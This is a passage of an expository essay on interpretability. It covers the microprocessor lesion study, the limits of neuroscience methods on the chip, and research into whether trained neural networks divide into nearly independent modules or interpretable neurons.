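"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" also specifies in advance that a satisfying answer would explain how transistors form gates and how gates form larger circuits, such as adders. A transistor in this chip is a switch, and the voltage on one of its three terminals determines whether current can flow between the other two. To make a NAND gate, an engineer places two transistors in a row between the output wire and the ground. A third, simpler transistor holds the output at 1 unless both switches are on, which drops it to 0. Several gates make a one-bit adder, which adds two binary digits and a carry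 from the column before. Its sum digit is 1 when an odd number of these three inputs are 1, and it passes on a carry when at least two are. A chain of eight such adders can add two eight-digit binary numbers.

The adder belongs to the arithmetic unit, and small memories called registers hold the numbers it works on. The chip reads an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch the right registers and the arithmetic unit on or off. The chip then carries out the instruction, stores the result and reads the next one. This cycle explains how a processor can run any program. Most computer science students learn it without hearing about any particular transistor.

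### Breaking one transistor at a time

For their lesion study, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

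The designers built no transistor for a particular game, but a researcher might conclude from the lesions that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong, paired with one whose removal stops only Space Invaders, even makes a double dissociation. Suppose that only one game has to subtract two numbers before it can draw its first frame. A transistor needed for subtraction would then seem specific to that game, and testing a fourth game that also subtracts would reveal the mistake. The harmless lesions are just as hard to interpret, since the chip may need those transistors for instructions that none of the games had reached yet.

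The lesions were also more complicated than removing a part, because Jonas and Kording held each transistor permanently on. In a NAND gate, this leaves a working inverter for the other input. In a NOR gate, the two transistors are wired in parallel, so either can pull the output down to 0, and holding one on fixes the output at 0. The same damage to the same type of part can therefore spare half of a gate's function or destroy all of it, depending on how the transistors are arranged. To interpret a lesion, a researcher must already know this arrangement, which the lesion was supposed to reveal.

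Larger lesions are easier to interpret. Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) describes an earlier thought experiment in which a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She finds that the ones with a faulty display all have damage to the video card, and concludes that the card is necessary for the display. She is right, because the card is a real module with one job. Jonas and Kording accept that removing the whole graphics chip might roughly separate functions in this way, but they object to describing such a direct localisation as understanding.

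### Two lesions at once

A single lesion shows what happens when one part fails and all the others work. It cannot show that two parts can replace each other, or that one does harm only when another is missing. The chip's 3,510 transistors make 6,158,295 pairs, and Jonas and Kording tested none of them. At 20 seconds per test, one computer would need about four years to try every pair in one game. The 7.2 billion triples would take more than 4,500 years.

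Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied this problem in a network small enough that they could damage many combinations of its parts. They used an evolutionary algorithm to build the network, which played Space Invaders. It received 12 numbers describing the screen and chose one of six actions. Its average score was 337, compared with 1,652 for a human and 148 for random play.

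When they cut one connection at a time, the most damaging cut was to a loop from neuron 0 back to itself. Yet removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections, including the loop, did no harm. Neuron 0 stood for the action "do nothing". An input called −4 excited it, and the loop inhibited it. Without the loop, neuron 0 won the competition between actions and the player froze. Cutting the connection from −4 as well restored the game.

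In simplified form, with 1 for normal play and 0 for a frozen player, the four cases are these:

| | Input −4 connected | Input −4 cut |
|---|---|---|
| **Loop intact** | 1 | 1 |
| **Loop cut** | 0 | 1 |

Someone who lesions the intact network one part at a time will conclude that the loop is vital and the input irrelevant. Fakhar and Hilgetag instead used the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. A part's Shapley value is the average change in score when that part is added, taken over every possible order of adding the parts one by one. Adding the loop raises the score by 1 if the input is present and changes nothing if it is absent, so the loop's value is ½. Adding the input lowers the score by 1 if the loop is absent and changes nothing if it is present, so the input's value is −½. The measure therefore detects the input's effect, which single lesions missed. Fakhar and Hilgetag point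 out that it does not show what any part computes. They found the mechanism by examining the activity of the few parts that the measure had ranked highly.

The measure would do much worse on the chip if the only score were whether a game starts. Suppose that no second lesion ever repairs the damage done by a first. Any set of transistors missing an indispensable one then scores 0, whichever one is missing, so all 1,560 or more indispensable transistors get exactly the same value. Combining lesions helps only if the experimenter also measures more than success or failure.

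### Recording the activity

Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning, meaning how its firing rate varies with some property of a stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared each transistor's recent spikes with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the researchers knew that none of the five they displayed was directly involved in setting it. The tuning probably appeared because the chip does different work at different stages of the game, and the stages also differ in brightness. A transistor that switches on often during a bright stage will look tuned to bright pixels whatever its function.

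They next looked at 64 transistors together. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but large groups switched together far more often than independent transistors would. This can happen because weak correlations add up. If every pair has a correlation of only 0.05, the variance of the number that switch at once is 1 + 63 × 0.05, or about four, times what it would be without correlation. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in living neurons and hoped to learn from it how neurons interact. The chip's transistors interact in a very simple way and still produce it, so the pattern is weak evidence for any particular type of interaction.

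Averaging the activity of a whole region, as brain scanners and some electrodes do, also gave results familiar from brain research. Each region had its own rhythms, and slow fluctuations were stronger than fast ones, in roughly the proportion that researchers often take as a sign that a brain is near a critical point. The chip's rhythms were by-products of whatever the program was repeating. Jonas and Kording had expected a few sharp peaks at particular frequencies but did not find them.

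They then used the regional averages to look for causes. Granger causality compares two predictions of a signal Y, one from Y's own past and one from the past of both X and Y. If adding X improves the prediction, X is said to "Granger-cause" Y. The method gave arrows between five regions, some of which were right:

| Result | Games | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| The decoder affects the status bits | All | True |
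| The decoder affects the registers | All | True |
| The registers affect the accumulator, a register for results | All | True |
| The two parts of the decoder affect each other | Donkey Kong | False, they work independently |
| The accumulator does not affect the registers | Pitfall | False, it does |

The output doesn't show which rows are true and which are false. A false one can arise when two regions share a cause. If a signal reaches region A after one step and region B after two, A's past will predict B even though A has no effect on B. Jonas and Kording used a version of the method that accounts for the other recorded regions, but no such correction can account for an unrecorded cause.

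These three analyses and the search for arrows would have gone wrong with almost any behaviour, because the error lies in inferring function from a statistical pattern. Better statistics can reduce one part of this error. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) returned to the same simulator and first established by experiment which transistors affected which, disturbing one at a time and recording which others changed within half a clock cycle. In the first stretch of Donkey Kong, only about 300 of 36,000 ordered pairs were cause and effect. They then trained a neural network to recognise such pairs from undisturbed recordings of half the transistors, and tested it on the other half.

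They scored each method by its average precision, which is 1 if it ranks every true pair above every false one, and close to 0.01 for random guesses when true pairs are this rare. Granger causality and plain correlation both scored 0.13, and the trained network scored 0.48. The network did almost as well or slightly better on the other two games, which were not in its training data. But training it required thousands of known cause-and-effect pairs from the same chip, and nobody has such data for most brains.

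The disturbances also showed that a transistor's influence can change while the wiring stays the same, which a fixed wiring diagram can't show. Transistor 452 affected a large part of the chip at one moment but few or no other transistors at two earlier moments. Part of the reason may be the separate graphics chip, which exchanges signals with the processor. Simon's table of couplings has one number for each pair of parts, but for this chip the table would have to change from one half-cycle to the next, depending on what the chip was doing. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024), which lists the chip among its benchmarks, also notes that knowing the physical connections is not enough to know the causal ones.

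### Real structure without a hierarchy

Two of the methods found real structure. The first grouped transistors by their connections and positions, much as biologists might sort neurons into types from a connectome. In a region containing three registers, it distinguished transistors that store a digit, transistors that mostly serve in inverters, and transistors that control when the registers exchange data with a shared set of wires. Jonas and Kording first published this result in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014) as evidence that the method worked. Three years later they called it "superficially impressive". Both descriptions are fair. The groups match distinctions that a chip designer would recognise, but the transistors are all physically of one type, and the list of groups does not explain what a register is for. The method may also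 have benefited from the researchers' choice of a region whose regular structure they already knew.

The second method, non-negative matrix factorisation, approximates the activity of all 3,510 transistors as mixtures of a few shared time courses. The table of activity *X* is roughly the product *WH*, where *H* holds the time courses, *W* holds the weight of each time course in each transistor's activity, and neither contains a negative number. Jonas and Kording chose six time courses because six gave the most interpretable result, and compared each with 25 signals whose meaning they knew. One time course followed the chip's clock, another the clock's opposite phase, and a third the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it.

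Jonas and Kording thought this told them little about how the chip processes information. That seems slightly too harsh. A researcher who knew only that the chip works in regular steps and keeps exchanging data with a memory could ask what happens between one read from memory and the next, and the answer is the instruction cycle. The greater difficulty is that Jonas and Kording could name the time courses only because they had the list of 25 signals. They had also made 150 comparisons and reported the clearest.

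Both methods sort the transistors at a single level, so neither could show that a few transistors make a gate, that gates make an adder, and that the adder does one step of an instruction. This shortcoming differs from a false arrow because the hierarchy would be missing even if every group the methods found were correct.

The wiring does contain that hierarchy, for someone who knows what to look for. In this type of chip, nearly every gate has one of the simpler transistors that hold an output at 1, so the 1,018 of them mark roughly a thousand gates. Engineers rely on such knowledge to recover an unknown design from its wiring. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of their field, the field has existed for two decades, and one of its aims is to extract a human-readable description of the chip's states from the wiring. Jonas and Kording make the same point about their own failure, saying they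 could have searched for an adder if they had known that processors contain them.

A researcher without this knowledge could try to work out the hierarchy from the bottom up. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster imagines setting the voltages on one transistor and watching its output, then doing the same with a handful until their logic is clear, and then with a small circuit such as an adder. Combined with the wiring diagram, the results could give a description that would satisfy an engineer. The plan depends on choosing transistors that work as a unit. A group made of half of one gate and half of another will follow no simple rule, and bad groups vastly outnumber good ones. Benster admits that in a brain nobody knows what the modules are, or whether they form a hierarchy at all.

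### Is a chip too unlike a brain?

The study divided neuroscientists even before it was published. Jonas recalls in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* that some people at an early presentation said they had the same idea ten years earlier, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. Jonas and Kording (2017) said in *PLOS Science Wednesday*, a public question session, that many colleagues accepted the criticism of every method except the one they used themselves.

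The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski told Science News that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading". Brains respond variably, and often have backup circuits that can take over when others fail. Evolution shaped them for particular tasks, while a small team designed the chip. A chip can run any program, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware". Sejnowski saw no reason why methods that suit one should work on the other.

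Some of these differences make the brain harder to study than the chip. If another circuit can compensate for a lesion, a harmless lesion is even weaker evidence than it is in the chip, and random variation adds noise to tuning curves. Jonas and Kording argue that a method that fails on a small, fully observable and perfectly repeatable system is unlikely to succeed on a larger and messier one.

The point about software is more serious, because the game cartridge stores what distinguishes Donkey Kong from Pitfall, and the same processor runs both. The chip also carries out one instruction at a time, so it uses the same registers and adder for everything. None of its transistors are responsible for Donkey Kong in particular, so an experimenter who looks for such transistors is bound to be misled. An animal's abilities, by contrast, do depend on its own neurons and synapses, many of which work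 on different tasks at the same time.

The small Space Invaders network helps separate these objections. It had no designer and no program apart from its connections, and its neurons worked in parallel, yet single lesions still misled the experimenters. The network did not learn while they damaged it, so it cannot show what happens in a brain that adapts, but it does show that single lesions can mislead in systems other than general-purpose chips.

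Jonas and Kording still go too far when they write that there is "little reason to assume" their methods would be more meaningful on brains. When Shiu and colleagues silenced neurons one at a time in their simulated fly, they picked out the three neurons that experiments had already linked to grooming. They were studying one reflex with a dedicated pathway and measured how much the output neuron's activity fell. Jonas and Kording had neither advantage with the chip. Their lesions could only stop a game or leave it running, a contrast that Benster also draws. In a study of young zebrafish that Benster describes, destroying small groups of neurons mostly made the fish swim more or less vigorously. In one case the fish swam more often after losing an area that researchers had thought important for swimming. Such results are puzzling, but an experimenter can learn more from a change of degree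 than from a blank screen.

### Were the games the right behaviour?

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, accept the study's result but draw a different lesson from it. They do not count ten seconds of a game that nobody is playing as behaviour. They think recording a whole game with a player would not have helped either, because Jonas and Kording had no hypothesis about what the chip was meant to achieve, so they could not choose among the endless patterns in the data. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study where the figures move, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and then ask how the chip implements each of these.

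In the question session, Jonas said he loved this paper and agreed that neuroscientists too often neglect formal descriptions of behaviour. The paper on the chip concedes much of the criticism in advance. It says the data missed many aspects of computation because the chip ran only a narrow range of games and was only starting them up. It also says that lesions would have been more meaningful if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation.

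But a careful study of Donkey Kong would mainly have explained Donkey Kong. A different processor running an equivalent program would produce the same game, so no one could identify the processor from the game's rules. Jonas and Kording used games in their experiments but judged the results against the instruction cycle, which explains a different phenomenon, the chip's ability to carry out instructions. Krakauer and colleagues are right that the analysis should begin with what the system does, but for this chip the relevant task is to add, compare, store and fetch.

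Suppose the chip only adds pairs of numbers, and the experimenter records all eight digits of every answer. Damage to the third adder in the chain can spoil the third digit and, through the carry, the digits above it, but never the two below. Lesioning each adder separately would therefore reveal how the adders are organised, because the pattern of errors would show that there are eight similar units, what order they come in, and which way the carry travels. Jonas and Kording knew that simple programs of this kind might separate the chip's computations, but they used only the games because nobody can yet load such a program into an animal.

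## Are trained neural networks nearly decomposable?

Engineers designed the adders in the 6502. The designers of a neural network choose how many units it has and which of them may connect, but training sets the weights, and nobody draws a circuit diagram of the result. Researchers can read every weight and activation exactly, as Jonas and Kording could with the chip, but they still have to find out whether the network has parts in Simon's sense. Simon's theory also needs some adapting before it applies to neural networks.

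### What could count as coupling

Simon's theorem concerns systems that settle over time, with each part reaching an internal balance before the whole system does. Most neural networks don't settle, because a forward pass computes each layer once, in order, and then stops. It therefore has no short run in which groups of units behave independently, or long run in which each group has reached an internal balance.

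In a neural network, depth can partly take the place of time. Suppose a network has two groups, A and B, each reduced to a single number, and each layer adds 1 per cent of each number to the other. After ten layers, B depends about a tenth as strongly on A's starting value as on its own. After 100 layers, it depends about three quarters as strongly. Ignoring the coupling therefore gives a good approximation in a shallow network but a poor one in a deep network, even though the coupling per layer is the same.

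Simon's other proposition, that an average is eventually enough to describe each group, does not generally apply to neural networks. Temperature differences inside a room die out, but differences inside a group of units need not shrink from layer to layer, so later units may depend on all the details. The theorem may still apply to recurrent networks near a steady state, because they feed their activity back into themselves at each step and can settle.

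Without the theorem, researchers need another way to measure coupling. The simplest measure is the size of the weights between two groups of units. Weights are easy to read and do not depend on the input, but they show only how one unit could affect another.

Ablation measures the actual effect of silencing parts of a network. Let *E*(A) be the change in some score after silencing group A, *E*(B) the change after silencing group B, and *E*(AB) the change after silencing both. The interaction is *E*(AB) − *E*(A) − *E*(B), which is zero if the two effects add up. In the simplified Space Invaders network, cutting the loop alone lowered the score by 1, while cutting the input alone or cutting both changed nothing, so the interaction was +1. An interaction may mean that A affects B, or that A and B do not affect each other but a later unit combines their outputs non-linearly. To tell these cases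 apart, the experimenter has to silence A and measure B's activity.

Cross-derivatives measure interaction for small changes. If *y* is the output and *a* and *b* are two activations, ∂²*y*/∂*a*∂*b* is the rate at which the effect of *b* changes as *a* changes. For the NAND gate's formula, 1 − *xy*, it is −1 everywhere. But the measure can miss an interaction. A ReLU unit outputs its total input if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. If that input is *a* + *b*, the cross-derivative is zero on both sides of the threshold. Yet when *b* is −1, setting it to 0 raises the output from 0 to 1 if *a* is 1, and changes nothing if *a* is 0.

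None of these measures comes with a guarantee like Ando and Simon's, that sufficiently weak coupling makes the simpler description accurate. An investigator who finds weak coupling still has to cut the links and check that the behaviour persists.

### The same system, coupled and uncoupled

Every measure of coupling also depends on the choice of variables. If a layer triples one number, *x*<sub>1</sub>, and leaves another, *x*<sub>2</sub>, unchanged, neither number affects the other. But if we describe the same layer using *u* = (*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)/√2 and *v* = (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)/√2, which rotates the axes by 45 degrees, *u* becomes 2*u* + *v* and *v* becomes *u* + 2*v*, so each variable affects the other.

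| | In the original variables | In the rotated variables |
|---|---|---|
| New value of the first variable | 3*x*<sub>1</sub> + 0*x*<sub>2</sub> | 2*u* + 1*v* |
| New value of the second variable | 0*x*<sub>1</sub> + 1*x*<sub>2</sub> | 1*u* + 2*v* |

Changing variables from *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> to *u* and *v* turns the matrix diag(3, 1) into [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Someone who recorded only *u* and *v* would correctly report strong coupling between them, even though *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are uncoupled.

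Units do have a special status, because the non-linear function acts on each unit separately. If two ReLU units receive 1 and −1, they output 1 and 0. In the rotated variables, the inputs are √2 and 0. Applying ReLU to these changes nothing, so rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Applying ReLU along different axes can therefore change what the network computes. The axes are much less constrained between the layers of a language model. Each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which later layers read, and the individual entries in that list have little significance of their own.

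A search for parts can therefore fail because it used the wrong variables, or succeed too easily, as in the example of the building with two rooms. New variables are evidence of parts only if they also separate the network's jobs on data not used to find them.

### Would training produce modules?

Simon's watchmaker argument depends on assembly piece by piece, and his later argument depends on selection acting on whole organisms. Neither carries over directly to gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. Gradient descent calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the network's error, then adjusts all the weights at once. The network is never half-built, so it can't fall apart partway through assembly, and each weight gets its own signal, much as each dial of the faulty safe clicks. This is an inference from how the algorithm works, not an experimental result.

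Coupling between weights can slow a search that changes one weight at a time without slowing gradient descent. Suppose the error depends on two weights as ½(3*a*² + *b*²), so that the best value of each weight is 0 whatever the other is. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the formula into *a*² + *ab* + *b*², and the best value of each weight now depends on the other. A search that perfects one weight at a time solves the uncoupled problem after changing each weight once. In the coupled problem, after the first round, each round of two changes leaves each weight a quarter as far from 0 as it was before. Plain gradient descent needs the same number of steps for both problems, because rotating the problem only rotates the path it takes. This equivalence fails for Adam, a popular variant that scales the step for each weight separately. Coupling of this kind would also slow an evolutionary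 search that altered one gene at a time.

Two simulations show that other pressures can produce modules. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved circuits of NAND gates to compute two exclusive-ors and combine the results with AND or OR. When the goal stayed the same, the circuits usually mixed the two exclusive-ors together. When the goal switched between AND and OR every 20 generations, the circuits developed a separate module for each exclusive-or, and these modules could stay the same while the rest of the circuit changed. Switching between goals that shared no subproblems did not produce modules.

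Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved small networks towards a fixed goal, which was to recognise patterns on the left and right halves of an artificial retina. Selection for performance alone produced densely interconnected networks. When they also selected for fewer connections, the networks evolved a separate part for each half of the retina.

Both teams used evolutionary search on problems they had built from independent pieces. It is unclear whether training a large network exerts similar pressure. Training often includes weight decay, which penalises the square of each weight, but this differs from a penalty per connection. One connection of strength 1 incurs a penalty of 1, while two of strength ½ incur a total of only ½, so weight decay favours spreading a job over more connections. Language models also learn from a mixture of many types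 of text in every batch, whereas Kashtan and Alon alternated between goals.

Anyone arguing that training favours something also has to define that thing. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, the blogger CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) started from the idea that circuits compete to survive training, as organisms do, but concluded that the harder problem is deciding where one circuit stops and another starts.

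### Groups in the weights

The most direct search for modules treats the weights as couplings. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan and colleagues (2021) represented each network as a graph, with units as points and the absolute values of the weights as link strengths, and looked for the division into groups with the lowest normalised cut. To calculate the normalised cut, one divides the total strength of the links leaving each group by the total strength of all links attached to its members, then adds the results. For the building with two rooms, the normalised cut is 2 × 0.04/2.04, or about 0.04. With equal coupling throughout, it is 2 × 4/6, or about 1.33.

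The trained networks were typically more clusterable than untrained ones, and often more clusterable than random networks with the same distribution of weights. The second result shows that training had arranged the weights, not just changed their sizes. But a network can be more clusterable than a random one and still have strong links between its groups.

Weights can also be misleading. In a ReLU network, multiplying every weight into a unit by ten and dividing every weight out of it by ten doesn't change the function the network computes, but it does change the graph and may change the best division into groups.

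In language models, the residual stream creates a more serious problem. A model may represent more features than the stream has dimensions, in which case their directions cannot all be at right angles. For example, three directions spread evenly in a plane are 120 degrees apart, so a unit that reads along one picks up −½ of whatever another carries. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such links interference weights when they are useless or harmful to the model's behaviour. Two components can have a large weight between them even if they never interact on real text. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the weights between features went unused across millions of tokens (words and fragments of words).

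Turner and colleagues therefore trained a one-layer model small enough to study weight by weight, and scored each weight by how much it affects the output and whether it helps. These scores depend on the data, so they lack the main advantage of weights, which is that one can read them without running the network. But they come closer to what Simon meant by coupling, the effect that one part's state actually has on another.

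### Subspaces that do separate jobs

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested how much the choice of variables matters. They looked for two subspaces of a network's activity, one for each of two tasks, using three increasingly flexible methods. They sorted the units into groups, rotated the axes first, or applied a general linear map, which can also stretch the space and tilt the axes towards each other. They assigned everything outside the two subspaces to a remainder.

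They then silenced one subspace at every time step and measured both tasks on new trials. Their double-dissociation index is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if that is negative. One set of recurrent networks saw moving coloured dots, in simplified form, and had to report either the motion or the colour:

| What they silenced | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
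|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| The remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6. The index is the smaller intended drop minus the larger unintended one, 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. A perfect separation would score only 0.37, because guessing would be right half the time. But silencing the remainder lowered accuracy by about 15 points on both tasks, so the two tasks also rely on something they share.

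The main comparison used networks of 256 units that had learned 11 tasks, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus or reporting the stronger of two stimuli. The networks differed in the non-linear function of their units, which was either softplus, whose output is never negative, or tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1.

| Double-dissociation index | Single units | After a rotation | After a general linear map |
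|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus networks | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh networks | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The units of a tanh network do not form separate parts for these tasks. A more thorough search for the best grouping of units raised the index only to 0.08. But a rotation alone revealed two subspaces, each of which mattered much more for one task than for the other. This may be because tanh is almost linear near zero, so a rotation there hardly affects the computation and training does little to align the tasks with units.

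Saha and colleagues checked whether the method was flexible enough to create the separation it found. In the motion and colour networks, random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009, and maps fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.01, compared with 0.26 for the real maps. The method also correctly found little separation when one task was the same comparison as the other with a delay added, with no linear map scoring above about 0.05. Whether a network is modular for a pair of tasks therefore depends on how much computation the tasks share.

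These results are for small recurrent networks. The abstract also mentions ablation for vision and language models, but the experiments on those models tested retrieval. In the image model Swin-Base, the researchers found a picture's nearest neighbours within each subspace. Neighbours in the style subspace shared the picture's artistic style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace did. When the researchers were limited to sorting units into groups, the ratio was 1.1. They separated grammar from meaning in language models in a similar way. The method hardly worked in the ResNet family of image models.

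Retrieval shows that information about style and content lies in different directions, but not that the model uses the two separately. In the motion and colour networks, for example, a single direction predicted the strength of the motion well, with an *R*² of 0.77, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Subspaces of about 15 dimensions were necessary to disrupt the decision. The evidence for separate jobs will remain weaker in large models than in the recurrent ones until someone removes the subspaces from large models and measures what they can still do.

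### A separate network for each class

Another approach is to cut a network into pieces and test whether it still works. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, tried this with classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories. They made one component for each class by copying the network and switching off half the copy's units, using training to choose which ones. Each component scored its own class, and the class with the highest score became the prediction.

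They set three requirements. The assembled components had to agree with the original network on at least 90 per cent of the hardest inputs, defined as the fifth of inputs on which the original network's top two scores were closest. Each component had to drop at least 30 per cent of the units. No two components could overlap by more than 0.5, where overlap is the number of units both use divided by the number that at least one of them uses.

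| Network and task | Disagreement on hard inputs | Largest overlap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 14 types of encyclopedia entry | 5.2% | 0.36 | Passes |
| BERT, 4 types of news | 21.3% | 0.40 | Fails |
| BERT, encyclopedia entries, components made by a standard pruning method | 1.0% | 0.99 | Fails |

The last row shows why the overlap matters. Wanda, a method for shrinking networks, preserved the answers almost perfectly, but only by giving all 14 classes practically the same sub-network. The two image classifiers that Lee and colleagues tested, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, failed in every configuration because the components either gave different answers from the original network too often or overlapped too much.

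Lee and colleagues conclude in their abstract that language models "largely preserve" their behaviour when decomposed and that vision models often do not. The results are weaker than that, since only one of the two language tasks passed. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks differ in subject and vocabulary as well as in the number of classes, so nobody can yet say why one passed and the other failed. A failure also shows only that one method found no suitable division, and another method might find one.

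Even the successful case falls short of near-decomposability, because its components share many units, whereas each cubicle in Simon's example belongs to only one room. Two components that each keep a randomly chosen half of the units will share a quarter of the units and together use three quarters, so their overlap is a third. The largest overlap in the successful case, 0.36, is only slightly higher, and it means that two components can have more than half their units in common. On average, each unit belongs to seven of the 14 components. The test therefore shows that the classes can do without some of each other's units.

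### Dividing the weights instead of the units

Parameter decomposition avoids the choice between units and subspaces by dividing the weights themselves. It looks for a set of simple components that add up to the network's weights, such that each input needs only a few of them. The rotated layer shows the idea:

[[2, 1], [1, 2]] = [[1.5, 1.5], [1.5, 1.5]] + [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]]

If *u* and *v* are equal, the second component contributes nothing, and if they are opposite, the first contributes nothing. These components are the original tripling and "leave unchanged" operations, written in the rotated variables. A researcher who saw only *u* and *v* could therefore recover the uncoupled description by checking which parts of the weights each input does not need.

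*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes the newest version, VPD. VPD builds on APD and SPD, which researchers had tried mainly on toy models. A second network learns to predict which components are important for each input, and ablating the others tests the prediction. VPD adds to SPD a penalty that favours components needed less often and a search for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant components. Random ablations can miss such combinations. For instance, if two components cancel each other, removing both does no harm but removing only one does.

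A successful decomposition of this type would show that most components can be left out most of the time, but not that the components an input needs act independently. Two components might be active on the same 1 per cent of inputs and strongly coupled on all of them. To show near-decomposability, one would also have to sort the components into groups and find that the effects between groups are small.

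### Clean neurons and weak coupling

Much of this work began because single neurons seemed to be poor parts to divide a network into. In language models, "neuron" usually means a unit in the MLP layers, which process each token separately. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

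In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread this evidence. He had helped to find the original examples. The cat and car neuron appears to detect a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one job, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

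Two further studies that autumn examined how neurons affect the rest of the model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. One neuron is active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, but it makes the same contribution in both cases, adding the word "John". Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in a larger Qwen model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had found that a model's computation could be described about as sparsely using neurons as using features extracted by a sparse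 autoencoder, a separately trained network.

Not everyone accepts the general conclusion. According to the news report on Cammarata's essay, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that for AlexNet, an image model from 2012, the main directions of variation in the activity gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did. This may not contradict Cammarata, who found that later design improvements made nearly every neuron in InceptionV1's last layer easy to interpret. But it suggests that whether neurons are the right variables depends on the network.

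If Cammarata is right about most neurons in most modern models, those networks have clean parts, but the parts could still be strongly coupled. Each NAND gate in the latch has one simple job, yet the latch works only because two of its gates are strongly coupled. A description of what each neuron detects and adds does not include how much its effect depends on other neurons.

Shone and Dunlap's results on facts show how much a network's apparent decomposability depends on what one measures. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the score of the correct answer, which leads its rival by 5.5. Silencing five of them leaves the answer unchanged, and silencing a sixth reverses it. An experimenter who records only whether the answer is right would see neurons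 that seem to matter only in combination, while one who records the score would see that their effects add up without any interaction. Backup neurons that become active only when others fail would produce a similar pattern of right and wrong answers, but they would really interact with the others. Recording both the score and the other neurons' activity would distinguish the two cases.

Sparse activity does help in one respect, by reducing the number of neuron pairs that could interact. If only 7.8 per cent of neurons matter for a given token, those pairs are about 0.6 per cent of all pairs. This resembles Simon's empty world, but such a network, like the ring of cubicles, need not divide into groups. The number of active neurons also grows with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9 per cent to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family,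 the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, which makes about 400 times as many pairs. To find out how many of those pairs are coupled, researchers would have to silence neurons together as well as one at a time.

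## Does knowing a network's components explain its behaviour?

Researchers may be able to explain some of a network's behaviours from its components even if the network does not divide neatly into parts. This is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field's task as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. Results so far range from a nearly complete account of a tiny network to explanations of small parts of what a commercial language model does.

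### Adding on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. Adding hours on a clock works the same way, with 12 in place of 113. The network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and learned to answer almost all the others correctly.

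The trained network places the numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation. If *a* and *b* are the inputs, *c* is a possible answer and *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, it works as follows:
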